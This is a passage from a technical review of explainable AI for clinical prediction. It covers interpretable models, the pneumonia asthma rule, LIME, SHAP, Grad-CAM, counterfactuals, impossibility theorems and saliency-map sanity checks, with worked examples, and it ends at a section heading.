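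Because each term is separate, developers can delete the asthma term or redraw it to show a higher risk. They have to use medical knowledge to decide how much higher, because they cannot estimate this from data in which asthmatic patients usually had intensive treatment.

Measuring accuracy would not have exposed the rule. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the rule probably improved the model's score. Caruana's slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), describe the uncorrected model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before being used for treatment decisions.

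The asthma case is good evidence that readable models help developers detect errors. The people who found the rule could inspect the whole model and consult doctors, with no patient waiting. The case is much weaker evidence about clinicians at the bedside, because none of them received a wrong recommendation for an asthmatic patient. A doctor who saw "asthma: lower risk" in a list of contributions might have objected, or might have overlooked it because the total agreed with her first impression.

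A chart of the neural network's average predictions for patients with and without asthma might also have revealed the rule, so the case doesn't show that developers need a readable model to find one. Rudin conceded a similar point about a network that had responded to the word "portable" on chest X-rays, a label for the type of X-ray machine. She thought either an interpretable model or an explained black box would have revealed this.

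### The case against post-hoc explanation

Rudin argued that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. She concluded that if an explanation is wrong in one case out of ten and users do not know which, they cannot trust it, and so they cannot trust the black box either.

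This premise applies to surrogate models, but narrower explanations can be completely true without replacing the model. For example, a hospital that can rerun the software can check the claim that a patient's prediction would have been different with a normal kidney result. Rudin mainly objected that such counterfactuals are insufficient, because several different changes might alter the prediction and the software cannot determine which one matters to the user.

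Software can compare a surrogate's output for the current patient with the original model's and withhold the explanation if they disagree, but it cannot as easily check whether they agree for the same reasons. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded from the weight on race that COMPAS depended on race. But race was correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race.

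Rudin's argument is therefore stronger when it is about faithfulness rather than fidelity. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made the more cautious claim that an explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Neither version justifies Rudin's conclusion, because a poor explanation is not evidence against a black box that has performed well in trials. Amann and colleagues noted that doctors already rely on laboratory tests they cannot fully explain.

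Another of Rudin's arguments is more relevant to clinicians. COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and many may not know that it is left out. A doctor who knows something about her patient that isn't in the record has the same problem, because she can't tell how far to adjust a score without knowing what went into it. A readable model would help her, and so, in part, would a plain list of inputs, which the FDA already recommends for some software.

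Babic and colleagues focused more on how explanations affect users. They argued that post-hoc reasons are not necessarily the real reasons for a prediction, but users still come away thinking they understand the model better, which they called "ersatz understanding". People also tend to turn partial explanations into misleading stories, become overconfident and defer to automated systems. Babic and colleagues concluded that regulators should not strictly require explanations, and should put more emphasis on clinical trials that test how riskier devices perform in the hands of their users.

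The first of these claims establishes a risk, and the others are predictions about behaviour that only experiments can confirm. An explanation can also be useful to a clinician who doesn't understand the neural network. If the explanation highlights the patient's shoulder, the clinician has a reason to reject a diagnosis of pneumonia, whatever else the network did. Amann and colleagues had this kind of check in mind.

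But this reply applies only to errors that are visible in the heatmap. If the network relied on the right area of the lung but misclassified it, the heatmap may look the same as it would for a correct diagnosis. Rudin gave an example in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost identical for the same photograph of a dog.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients, because they fail in various ways that can mislead the person making the decision. They favoured rigorous validation, which tests how well the model performs on the patients it will serve, as a more direct way to achieve those aims. In a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman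 Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended explanations for auditing models and said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on.

Amann and colleagues' point about error rates is the best reply, since validation does not identify the patients the tool is wrong about. The asthma rule is a further problem because it would have passed validation on past records. A clinical trial might have exposed it, but only after the hospital had sent some asthmatic patients home. Validation therefore cannot replace inspection of models by developers, which Ghassemi also wanted. Whether it should replace explanations for clinicians depends on whether those explanations help them catch the tool's mistakes.

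The philosopher Thomas Grote compared explainable AI with reliabilism, here the view that a good track record is enough to justify relying on a model. He preferred a third option, building medical models to be interpretable from the start.

### The dispute over accuracy

Whether hospitals should follow Grote's advice depends partly on how much accuracy they would lose. Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. She argued that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on tables with meaningful inputs. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She also reported that a model with three rules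 predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Caruana and colleagues' comparison supports her only in part. It gives the AUC for five methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset about readmission within 30 days:

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
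| LogitBoost (many small models, each correcting the last) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M was the most accurate method for pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost, a black box, for readmission. Logistic regression, the most familiar readable method, scored about three points lower on readmission. The readmission GA2M closed this gap partly by using more than 4,000 terms, which made it harder to read. Caruana and colleagues made it manageable by sorting the terms by their effect on each patient, and they displayed the top six for three patients. They acknowledged that six terms were not a complete explanation. Often fewer than 100 terms mattered for a given patient, but even a few dozen would be far more than Rudin's limit of about seven.

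Rudin expected accurate simple models to exist because many different models often fit data from a limited number of patients almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She presented this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't guarantee an accurate simple model for any particular dataset.

Simple models also have a medical drawback, which follows from how algorithms search for them. Rudin described methods that minimise

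(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ is the loss of accuracy that developers will accept to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a new rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place. A rule about a dangerous condition that affects one patient in 200 cannot do this, however well it works for those patients. Developers can choose a smaller λ, but the model will then tend to grow.

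Researchers disagree more about images. Babic and colleagues accepted that simple models may do as well on structured records, but expected them to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences, which contain enormous numbers of inputs. Rudin's work on prototype networks suggests otherwise for images, since she reported that they were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But her example was classifying birds, and people can read only the last step of those networks.

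Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy for a readable model when fairness is a concern, such as when software helps decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine. For detecting abnormal heart rhythms, they thought accuracy mattered more than understanding. A less accurate readable model could still be better for patients if clinicians made better use of its advice.

### Transparent models and large mistakes

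*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants had a model with two inputs, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, and the rest saw a black box. All participants saw the same facts about each apartment, and the models' predictions were almost always identical, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

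In the first experiment, seeing the weights of the two-input model helped people guess its predictions, as Adadi and Berrada had noted. These participants also reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions than people with the eight-input black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Yet they followed the predictions no more closely. Doing so would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

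To test whether participants would catch errors, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than those who could not, even though their screens showed the weight that caused the error. A second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result.

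In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer affected error detection. The fourth experiment added a warning to some screens that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse when there was no warning. Participants who saw the warning moved further from the model's price, and the researchers found no significant difference between visible and hidden weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, an explanation that the results fit but do not prove.

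The participants were lay people pricing apartments with one kind of model, and a doctor brings much more knowledge to a chest X-ray. But the experiments undermine the assumption that people who can read a model will catch its mistakes, so readability alone does not ensure that clinicians will reject wrong advice. Readability did help the researchers, who designed the test apartments by looking at the model's weights and noticing how much it would overvalue an extra bathroom.

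## How post-hoc methods compute an explanation, and what can be proved about them

In the apartment experiments, people missed an error while looking at the model's real weights. Clinicians usually see post-hoc explanations, which are less direct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) lists LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM among the techniques researchers have introduced in medical imaging. All three produce feature attributions rather than counterfactual explanations.

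Two invented models make the methods easier to compare. Both use only low blood pressure and high blood lactate to predict the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate. Lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Patient's signs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| High lactate only | 20% | 32% |
| Low blood pressure only | 16% | 28% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

In Model B, high lactate always adds 22 points and low blood pressure 18. Model A's output rises mainly when the two occur together. For a patient with both signs, either model gives 50%.

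### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It answers the question of which simple formula best imitates the model for cases similar to this one. The software proceeds as follows:

1. It describes the case as a set of pieces that can be present or absent, such as words in a letter or patches of similar pixels in an image.
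2. It makes altered copies of the case by removing pieces at random. In an image, it greys out the patches.
3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller for copies that differ more from the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the results, using no more than a set number of pieces, and displays the coefficients.

In slightly simplified notation, LIME chooses the linear model *g* that minimises

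Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*), where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *f* is the black-box model, *x* is the patient's data and *z* is an altered copy of *x*. *D* measures the distance between *x* and *z*, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is a penalty that rules out formulas with too many terms.

The width can change the explanation a great deal. The patient with both signs has only three altered copies: one without high lactate, one without low blood pressure, and one with neither sign. Suppose *D*² is the number of signs removed, so that a copy missing both has the square of the weight of a copy missing one. The coefficients are then:

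| Weight of copies missing one sign, and both | Model A: lactate, blood pressure | Model B: lactate, blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (very wide) | 22, 18 | 22, 18 |
| 1/3 and 1/9 | 28, 24 | 22, 18 |
| Both close to 0 (very narrow) | 34, 30 | 22, 18 |

All three rows are correct LIME output for Model A. In the narrowest neighbourhood, the coefficients equal the drop in Model A's prediction when one sign disappears (50 − 16 and 50 − 20). In the widest, the coefficients do not show the difference between the models. A screen that shows a doctor "lactate: 28" does not normally show σ.

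She also does not see how the software divided the case into pieces, what it substituted for the pieces it removed, or how many copies it made. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Because the copies are random, a second run can give somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concludes that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty.

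Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, some model behaviour cannot be described in terms of the chosen pieces. They give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no set of patches can explain. The same would apply to a network that responds to the overall exposure of an X-ray. Second, a model may be so irregular around the case that no linear formula imitates it well. The software can measure how well the formula fits the altered copies and report this to the user, so a hospital could reasonably ask a vendor for that figure.

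### Shapley values and SHAP

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the rule divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline prediction among the inputs. The software starts from the baseline, adds the patient's actual values one at a time, and records each change in the prediction. The changes depend on the order in which the values are added, so the software averages each input's change over every order.

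For the patient with both signs, with the case of neither sign as the baseline, the calculation is short:

| Order | Model A: lactate, blood pressure | Model B: lactate, blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | +10, +30 | +22, +18 |
| Blood pressure first | +34, +6 | +22, +18 |
| Average (Shapley values) | 22, 18 | 22, 18 |

The two explanations are identical, but a clinician may well ask next what the model would predict if the patient's blood pressure were normal. Model A would predict 20% and Model B would predict 32%. A ward that calls the intensive care team at 30% would make the call only if it used Model B.

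More than two models share this explanation. If a model predicts 10% with neither finding and 50% with both, a reader can infer only one more thing from Shapley values of 22 for high lactate and 18 for low blood pressure, which is that the prediction is 4 percentage points higher for high lactate alone than for low blood pressure alone. The prediction for high lactate with normal blood pressure could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

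None of these figures measures the effect of a treatment. As the asthma rule showed, a correct prediction can be an unsafe guide to treatment. If a doctor gives this patient a drug that raises her blood pressure, Model A's prediction may fall from 50% to 20%, but her actual risk may hardly change. The model learned from patients whose pressure was normal for other reasons, and the drug may not treat the cause of her low pressure.

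For a model with *p* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The value function *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP, now one of the most widely used attribution methods, on this rule. They considered explanations that add up one score per input and proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. An absent input scores zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does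 not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties. For example, Model A's narrow coefficients of 34 and 30 add up to 64, but the prediction is only 40 points above the baseline. The proof does not show that a clinician needs to divide a prediction among its inputs, and she does not need to do so for the question about normal blood pressure.

The proof also does not specify *v*. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee defined *v*(*S*) as the model's average prediction over cases that share the known values. Because this is hard to estimate, they offered two approximations. One assumes the inputs are independent, and the other also assumes the model is linear, so that average values can replace the missing ones.

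The baseline matters as much as the value function. Suppose the software uses a baseline group of patients who all have high lactate and normal blood pressure. Lactate then scores zero because this patient also has high lactate, while low blood pressure scores 30 in Model A and 18 in Model B. This baseline reveals a difference between the models that the original baseline hid, but a user who sees only a bar chart has no reason to ask for a different baseline.

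Exact calculation is rarely possible. A model with 46 inputs, like the one for pneumonia, has about 70 trillion sets *S*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, therefore samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. It gives most weight to sets that contain very few or nearly all of the inputs. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP tool's results with exact values on classifiers for which both were available, and found that the order of importance almost never matched.

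### Patients who could not exist

Haemoglobin and haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, rise and fall together. Software that assumes they are independent may pair an anaemic patient's very low haemoglobin with another patient's normal haematocrit. This combination does not appear in the training data and, apart from laboratory errors, does not occur in real patients. The model still returns a number, which goes into the average.

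The calculation in which this happens uses the *marginal* value function, also known as the interventional one. The alternative is the *conditional* value function, which draws the missing inputs only from patients who resemble this one in the known inputs:

- marginal: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) ]
- conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ]

Here *x*ₛ stands for the patient's known values and *X*ᵣ for the remaining inputs.

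*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticizes the marginal version for forcing the model to extrapolate to cases unlike its training data. It also describes how a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but not in the artificial cases, so that its explanations look fair. LIME has the same weakness whenever it separates pieces that normally occur together.

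The conditional version avoids impossible patients but can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model uses haemoglobin and ignores haematocrit, and either blood value determines the other exactly. The model's average prediction is 10%, and its prediction for an anaemic patient is 30%. The marginal version credits haemoglobin with all 20 points. The conditional version gives 10 points to each, because anyone who knows the haematocrit can infer the haemoglobin. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the marginal version guarantees a score of zero for an input that never affects the prediction.

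Either failure would mislead someone looking for a spurious feature. The conditional version can make a model appear to use a ward code that it ignores, and the marginal version can reflect how the model treats combinations of ward and diagnosis that never occur. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the most widely used software default to the marginal version, while the conditional version is right for finding which inputs carry information about the prediction among real cases. Both versions produce the same kind of bar chart, so readers can't tell from its appearance which one was used.

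### Grad-CAM

Heatmaps on chest X-rays often come from Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping). It works on convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image and record where each filter's pattern occurs. Each filter's results form a grid called a feature map, and later layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer to show which regions of the image support a chosen diagnosis.

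Let *y* be the network's score for pneumonia and *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the value of map *k* in cell (*i*, *j*). The software first works out how sensitive the score is to each map, then adds up the maps using these sensitivities as weights:

- αₖ = the average over all cells of ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)
- heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.3. A cell where the maps have the values 4 and 2 gets a heat of 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. A cell with the values 1 and 5 comes to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which the software replaces with zero. The second cell counted against pneumonia, but on the screen it looks the same as a cell that made no difference.

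The grid is also coarse. A common type of network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a map of 7 by 7 cells. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell is about 5 centimetres wide. The smooth outline the doctor sees comes from enlarging the grid. The developer chooses the layer and the colour scale. If the software stretches the scale so that the cell with the highest value is always red, weak evidence looks as vivid as strong evidence.

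Unlike LIME and SHAP, Grad-CAM does not run the network on altered images, so it avoids artificial patients. But it also does not directly show what the network would predict if the coloured patch of lung were clear. The sensitivities describe very small changes in the maps, and the network may respond differently to large ones. The *Grad-CAM* paper reports that heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both made the same predictions. This supports using heatmaps to choose between models, but rejecting a single wrong diagnosis is a different task.

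### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people affected by automated decisions what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In its basic form, the software looks for the smallest change *d* to the patient's record *x* that alters the label *c*:

minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *c*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *c*(*x*)

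Suppose the ward's software raises an alarm above 30%. For Model A, the alarm stops if either sign becomes normal. For Model B, normal lactate stops the alarm (28%) but normal blood pressure does not (32%). A counterfactual can reveal this difference, which the Shapley values do not show. But if the threshold is 40%, correcting either sign stops the alarm for both models, and the counterfactuals are identical.

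Which change is smallest depends on the units. Suppose a different model would change its answer if lactate fell by 2 units or if blood pressure rose by 10. In raw numbers, the lactate change is smaller. But if lactate typically varies between patients by 1 unit and blood pressure by 20, the lactate change is two typical deviations and the blood pressure change is half of one. Developers also decide which inputs may change, since it is little use telling a doctor that the patient would be safe if she were 20 years younger.

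The software may not find the smallest change that would alter the label. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest case with a different label, so every closer case is guaranteed to keep the original label. Practical programs usually search nearby and stop when they find any case with a different label. This is a weak counterfactual, which shows that one hypothetical patient would get a different label but guarantees nothing about patients between that one and the real patient.

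### The impossibility theorems

Models A and B share an explanation because two scores cannot record everything a model does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They asked whether an input's score alone is enough to work out how the model responds when that input moves away from the patient's actual value.

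The theorems apply to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average baseline prediction. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which accumulates the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the case. The theorems do not cover LIME, Grad-CAM or counterfactuals.

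Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the input varies over a continuous range, though they say that a similar proof works for inputs with more than a few distinct values. They assume that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this last condition, but linear models do not.

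A model with age as its only input illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the patient is 60 and the model predicts 20% for everyone from 55 to 65. By completeness, the score for age is 20% minus the average prediction. That average might be 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on what the model predicts for people in their eighties, so the score could be +10, 0 or −10 percentage points even though the model behaves identically around 60. Age can also score zero in a model whose prediction climbs steeply at 60. For any local behaviour and any score, some model has both, and linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

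The main theorem puts this in terms of a test. A user must decide from the score whether, say, the model's prediction rises or falls with age near 60. Whatever rule she uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst-case figures over the models she has to distinguish. If her rule has a sensitivity of 70%, its specificity is at most 30%, which she could match by guessing at random. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that a higher value would raise the prediction, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues applied the second point to a watermark on an X-ray, and to a published analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

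This result shows that a user who knows only that the model is a neural network has no guarantee that the score is reliable, but it doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues partly addressed that question with a very simple family of curves, *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn at random. Under the conditions they set, the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. In their tests on trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case, while simpler local methods sometimes did better on tabular data.

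They propose querying the model directly, by changing an input many times and checking whether the output changes. Suppose the smallest change in output that matters is a twentieth of the largest change possible given the model's steepness. By their formula, 22 random queries have at least a 90% chance of detecting a response and never give a false positive. The number of queries needed rises quickly when inputs must change together. For a watermark of 10 pixels, they estimated roughly 20,000 queries under conditions they specified. A hospital can run these tests only if the vendor allows it to enter invented cases.

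### Shapley values and relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva raised a different objection, which applies even to exact Shapley values. They called a set of inputs sufficient if their values guarantee the prediction, and minimal if no input can be left out without losing that guarantee. An input is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

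One of their examples has three yes-or-no inputs and can be illustrated with an invented alarm. For patients with a previous heart attack, the alarm sounds if troponin, a marker of heart damage, is raised. For everyone else, it sounds if they have chest pain. The alarm stays silent for a woman with a previous heart attack, normal troponin and chest pain. The first two facts guarantee this, so her chest pain is irrelevant.

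Huang and Marques-Silva assumed that every combination of inputs is equally common. Under that assumption, the alarm sounds for half of all patients, and this patient's Shapley values are −25 points for the previous heart attack, −37.5 for the normal troponin and +12.5 for the chest pain. The score for chest pain is positive because the calculation averages over patients without a previous heart attack, for whom chest pain does affect the alarm. Chest pain has no effect on the alarm in patients like her, which could be the flaw that a doctor needs to notice. But the doctor might read the positive score as a sign that her pain counted towards an alarm and was outweighed by the other inputs.

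*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any even number of inputs from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no model and a case in which SHAP gives an irrelevant input a non-zero score and a relevant input a score of zero. Such proofs show that the failures exist for models of many sizes, but not how common they are among models that hospitals use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) leaves the distribution of affected models to further research.

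### Replies from defenders of attribution

Some of the critics' later work attributes the errors to the value function rather than to Shapley's rule. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that a value function must have to avoid the known errors, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a replacement value function and reports that it eliminates them. In the alarm example, one could let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the inputs in *S* guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. Chest pain would then score zero, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. But the proposed functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, and they address the narrower question of what was sufficient for the output.

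Others reply that critics and users are using the same words to ask different questions. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant". An input may have no effect on the model's output, no statistical association with the outcome, no value for improving predictions, or no causal effect. For the model that uses only haemoglobin, haematocrit is irrelevant in the first sense, but it may still be associated with the patient's outcome. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat methods as interchangeable, or benchmark them against each other, only if they target the same meaning.

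*InstaSHAP* (2025) applies similar reasoning to scores of zero. The score for age can be zero at one age even if the model uses age, so to tell whether a model uses an input, one should look at that input's scores across many patients. This is a fair defence of Shapley values as a tool for developers, but it helps a clinician less, because she sees the scores for only one patient.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete all at once. It proposes combining attributions from several models and accepting that some inputs have no definite order. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proves a positive result for scores given to groups. A screen based on these results might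 show one joint score for haemoglobin and haematocrit without stating their relative importance.

The remaining reply is to restrict the models. Günther and colleagues asked how much an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They compared all the models that would give this prediction with those that would also give this explanation. They called the explanation informative if the second group was less able to fit random labels, a standard measure of complexity. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth but passes for trees of limited depth, given enough data points. Counterfactuals fail for differentiable functions in general but pass if the function's steepness is limited.

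In an additive model with no interactions between inputs, SHAP correctly gives the height of each input's curve at the patient's value, measured from the curve's average. Günther and colleagues' standard is demanding enough to classify even this as uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because the height at age 60 then can't be used to infer anything about the height at age 61. The SHAP values might still be enough for a doctor who only wants to know how the software arrived at this patient's total. If she wants to know whether a small error in the blood pressure reading would change the advice, she needs to know how the model behaves at nearby values.

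Developers could supply that information. Günther and colleagues proved that, for functions whose steepness is limited, an explanation based on the model's gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee of how little it varies within a stated distance of the case. For a risk score, the vendor might certify that the explanation changes only slightly while systolic pressure stays within 10 points of the recorded value. The hospital cannot derive this guarantee from the explanation on the screen, so it would have to get it from someone with access to the model.

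## Tests of whether explanations reflect the model

A proof shows that attribution scores can mislead, but not how badly heatmaps mislead on real chest X-rays. Researchers have investigated this without studying clinicians, by damaging a model, editing its inputs, or comparing its explanations with experts' marks. Some of these tests measure faithfulness, or whether an explanation reflects the model, while others mainly measure plausibility, or whether it looks right to a person.

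### Randomizing the network

If a heatmap explains a network, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap for the same image. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so if its heatmap looks like the original, the original did not depend on what the network had learned.

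The researchers' largest network classified everyday photographs, and smaller ones classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. When the researchers randomized layers, Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same picture no matter how many layers they randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also failed the test.

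Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might carry the label "seven", and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so a casual viewer might find the explanation convincing.

The failing heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. An X-ray has many edges, such as the ribs and the border of the heart, so these heatmaps could look anatomically precise without containing any information about the diagnosis.

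In the test of integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores lost their relation to the original ones almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still recognisable. This is because the method multiplies the accumulated sensitivity by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, and bright shapes remain visible even if the sensitivities are random.

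*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the weight test to eight methods, using 10,675 chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung and 14,863 for detecting pneumonia. A method passed if randomizing the whole network changed its heatmaps at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Five methods failed for collapsed lung and two for pneumonia. The table compares six of the methods across the two studies and leaves out the other two, which were smoothed versions of gradient methods.

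| Method | Everyday images (2018) | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI (integrated gradients, grouped into regions) | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

Only Grad-CAM passed everywhere. Some of the other results reversed, probably in part because the studies had different standards for passing. The standard that Arun and colleagues used is lenient towards a method that draws much the same picture for every patient, because randomization then has to change the pictures very little for the method to pass. Results also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a modified test in which each image contained two objects and only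 one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both passed. A failed test is therefore a reason to doubt a method on one kind of image, but it does not rule the method out permanently.

The result for Grad-CAM has held up on newer models. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention weights. Randomizing only the final layer removed almost all correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM heatmaps (0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer). Passing this test shows only that a heatmap depends on the model's weights, and such a heatmap can still omit or misplace whatever decided the diagnosis.

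### Deleting what the explanation highlights

A more direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure the change in the model's output. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) calls this a deletion test. Suppose a network gives a 90% probability of pneumonia. If greying out the reddest patch of the heatmap lowers this to 30%, and greying out a random patch of the same size lowers it only to 85%, then the heatmap has marked an area the network used. If both changes give 85%, it has not. An insertion test adds inputs back and checks whether the model's performance recovers.

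The test has the same weakness as LIME, because the network may be reacting to the unfamiliar grey square instead of the missing lung.

Bodria and colleagues also describe a measure of stability, which checks whether similar patients get similar explanations. For a patient *x* with explanation *e*ₓ, it is the largest value of

‖*e*ₓ − *e*ₓ′‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

over the patients *x*′ who closely resemble *x*. A large value means that a trivial difference between two patients can produce very different explanations. This is alarming if the model treats both patients in the same way. If the model's own behaviour changes abruptly between them, a faithful explanation ought to change as well.

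### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

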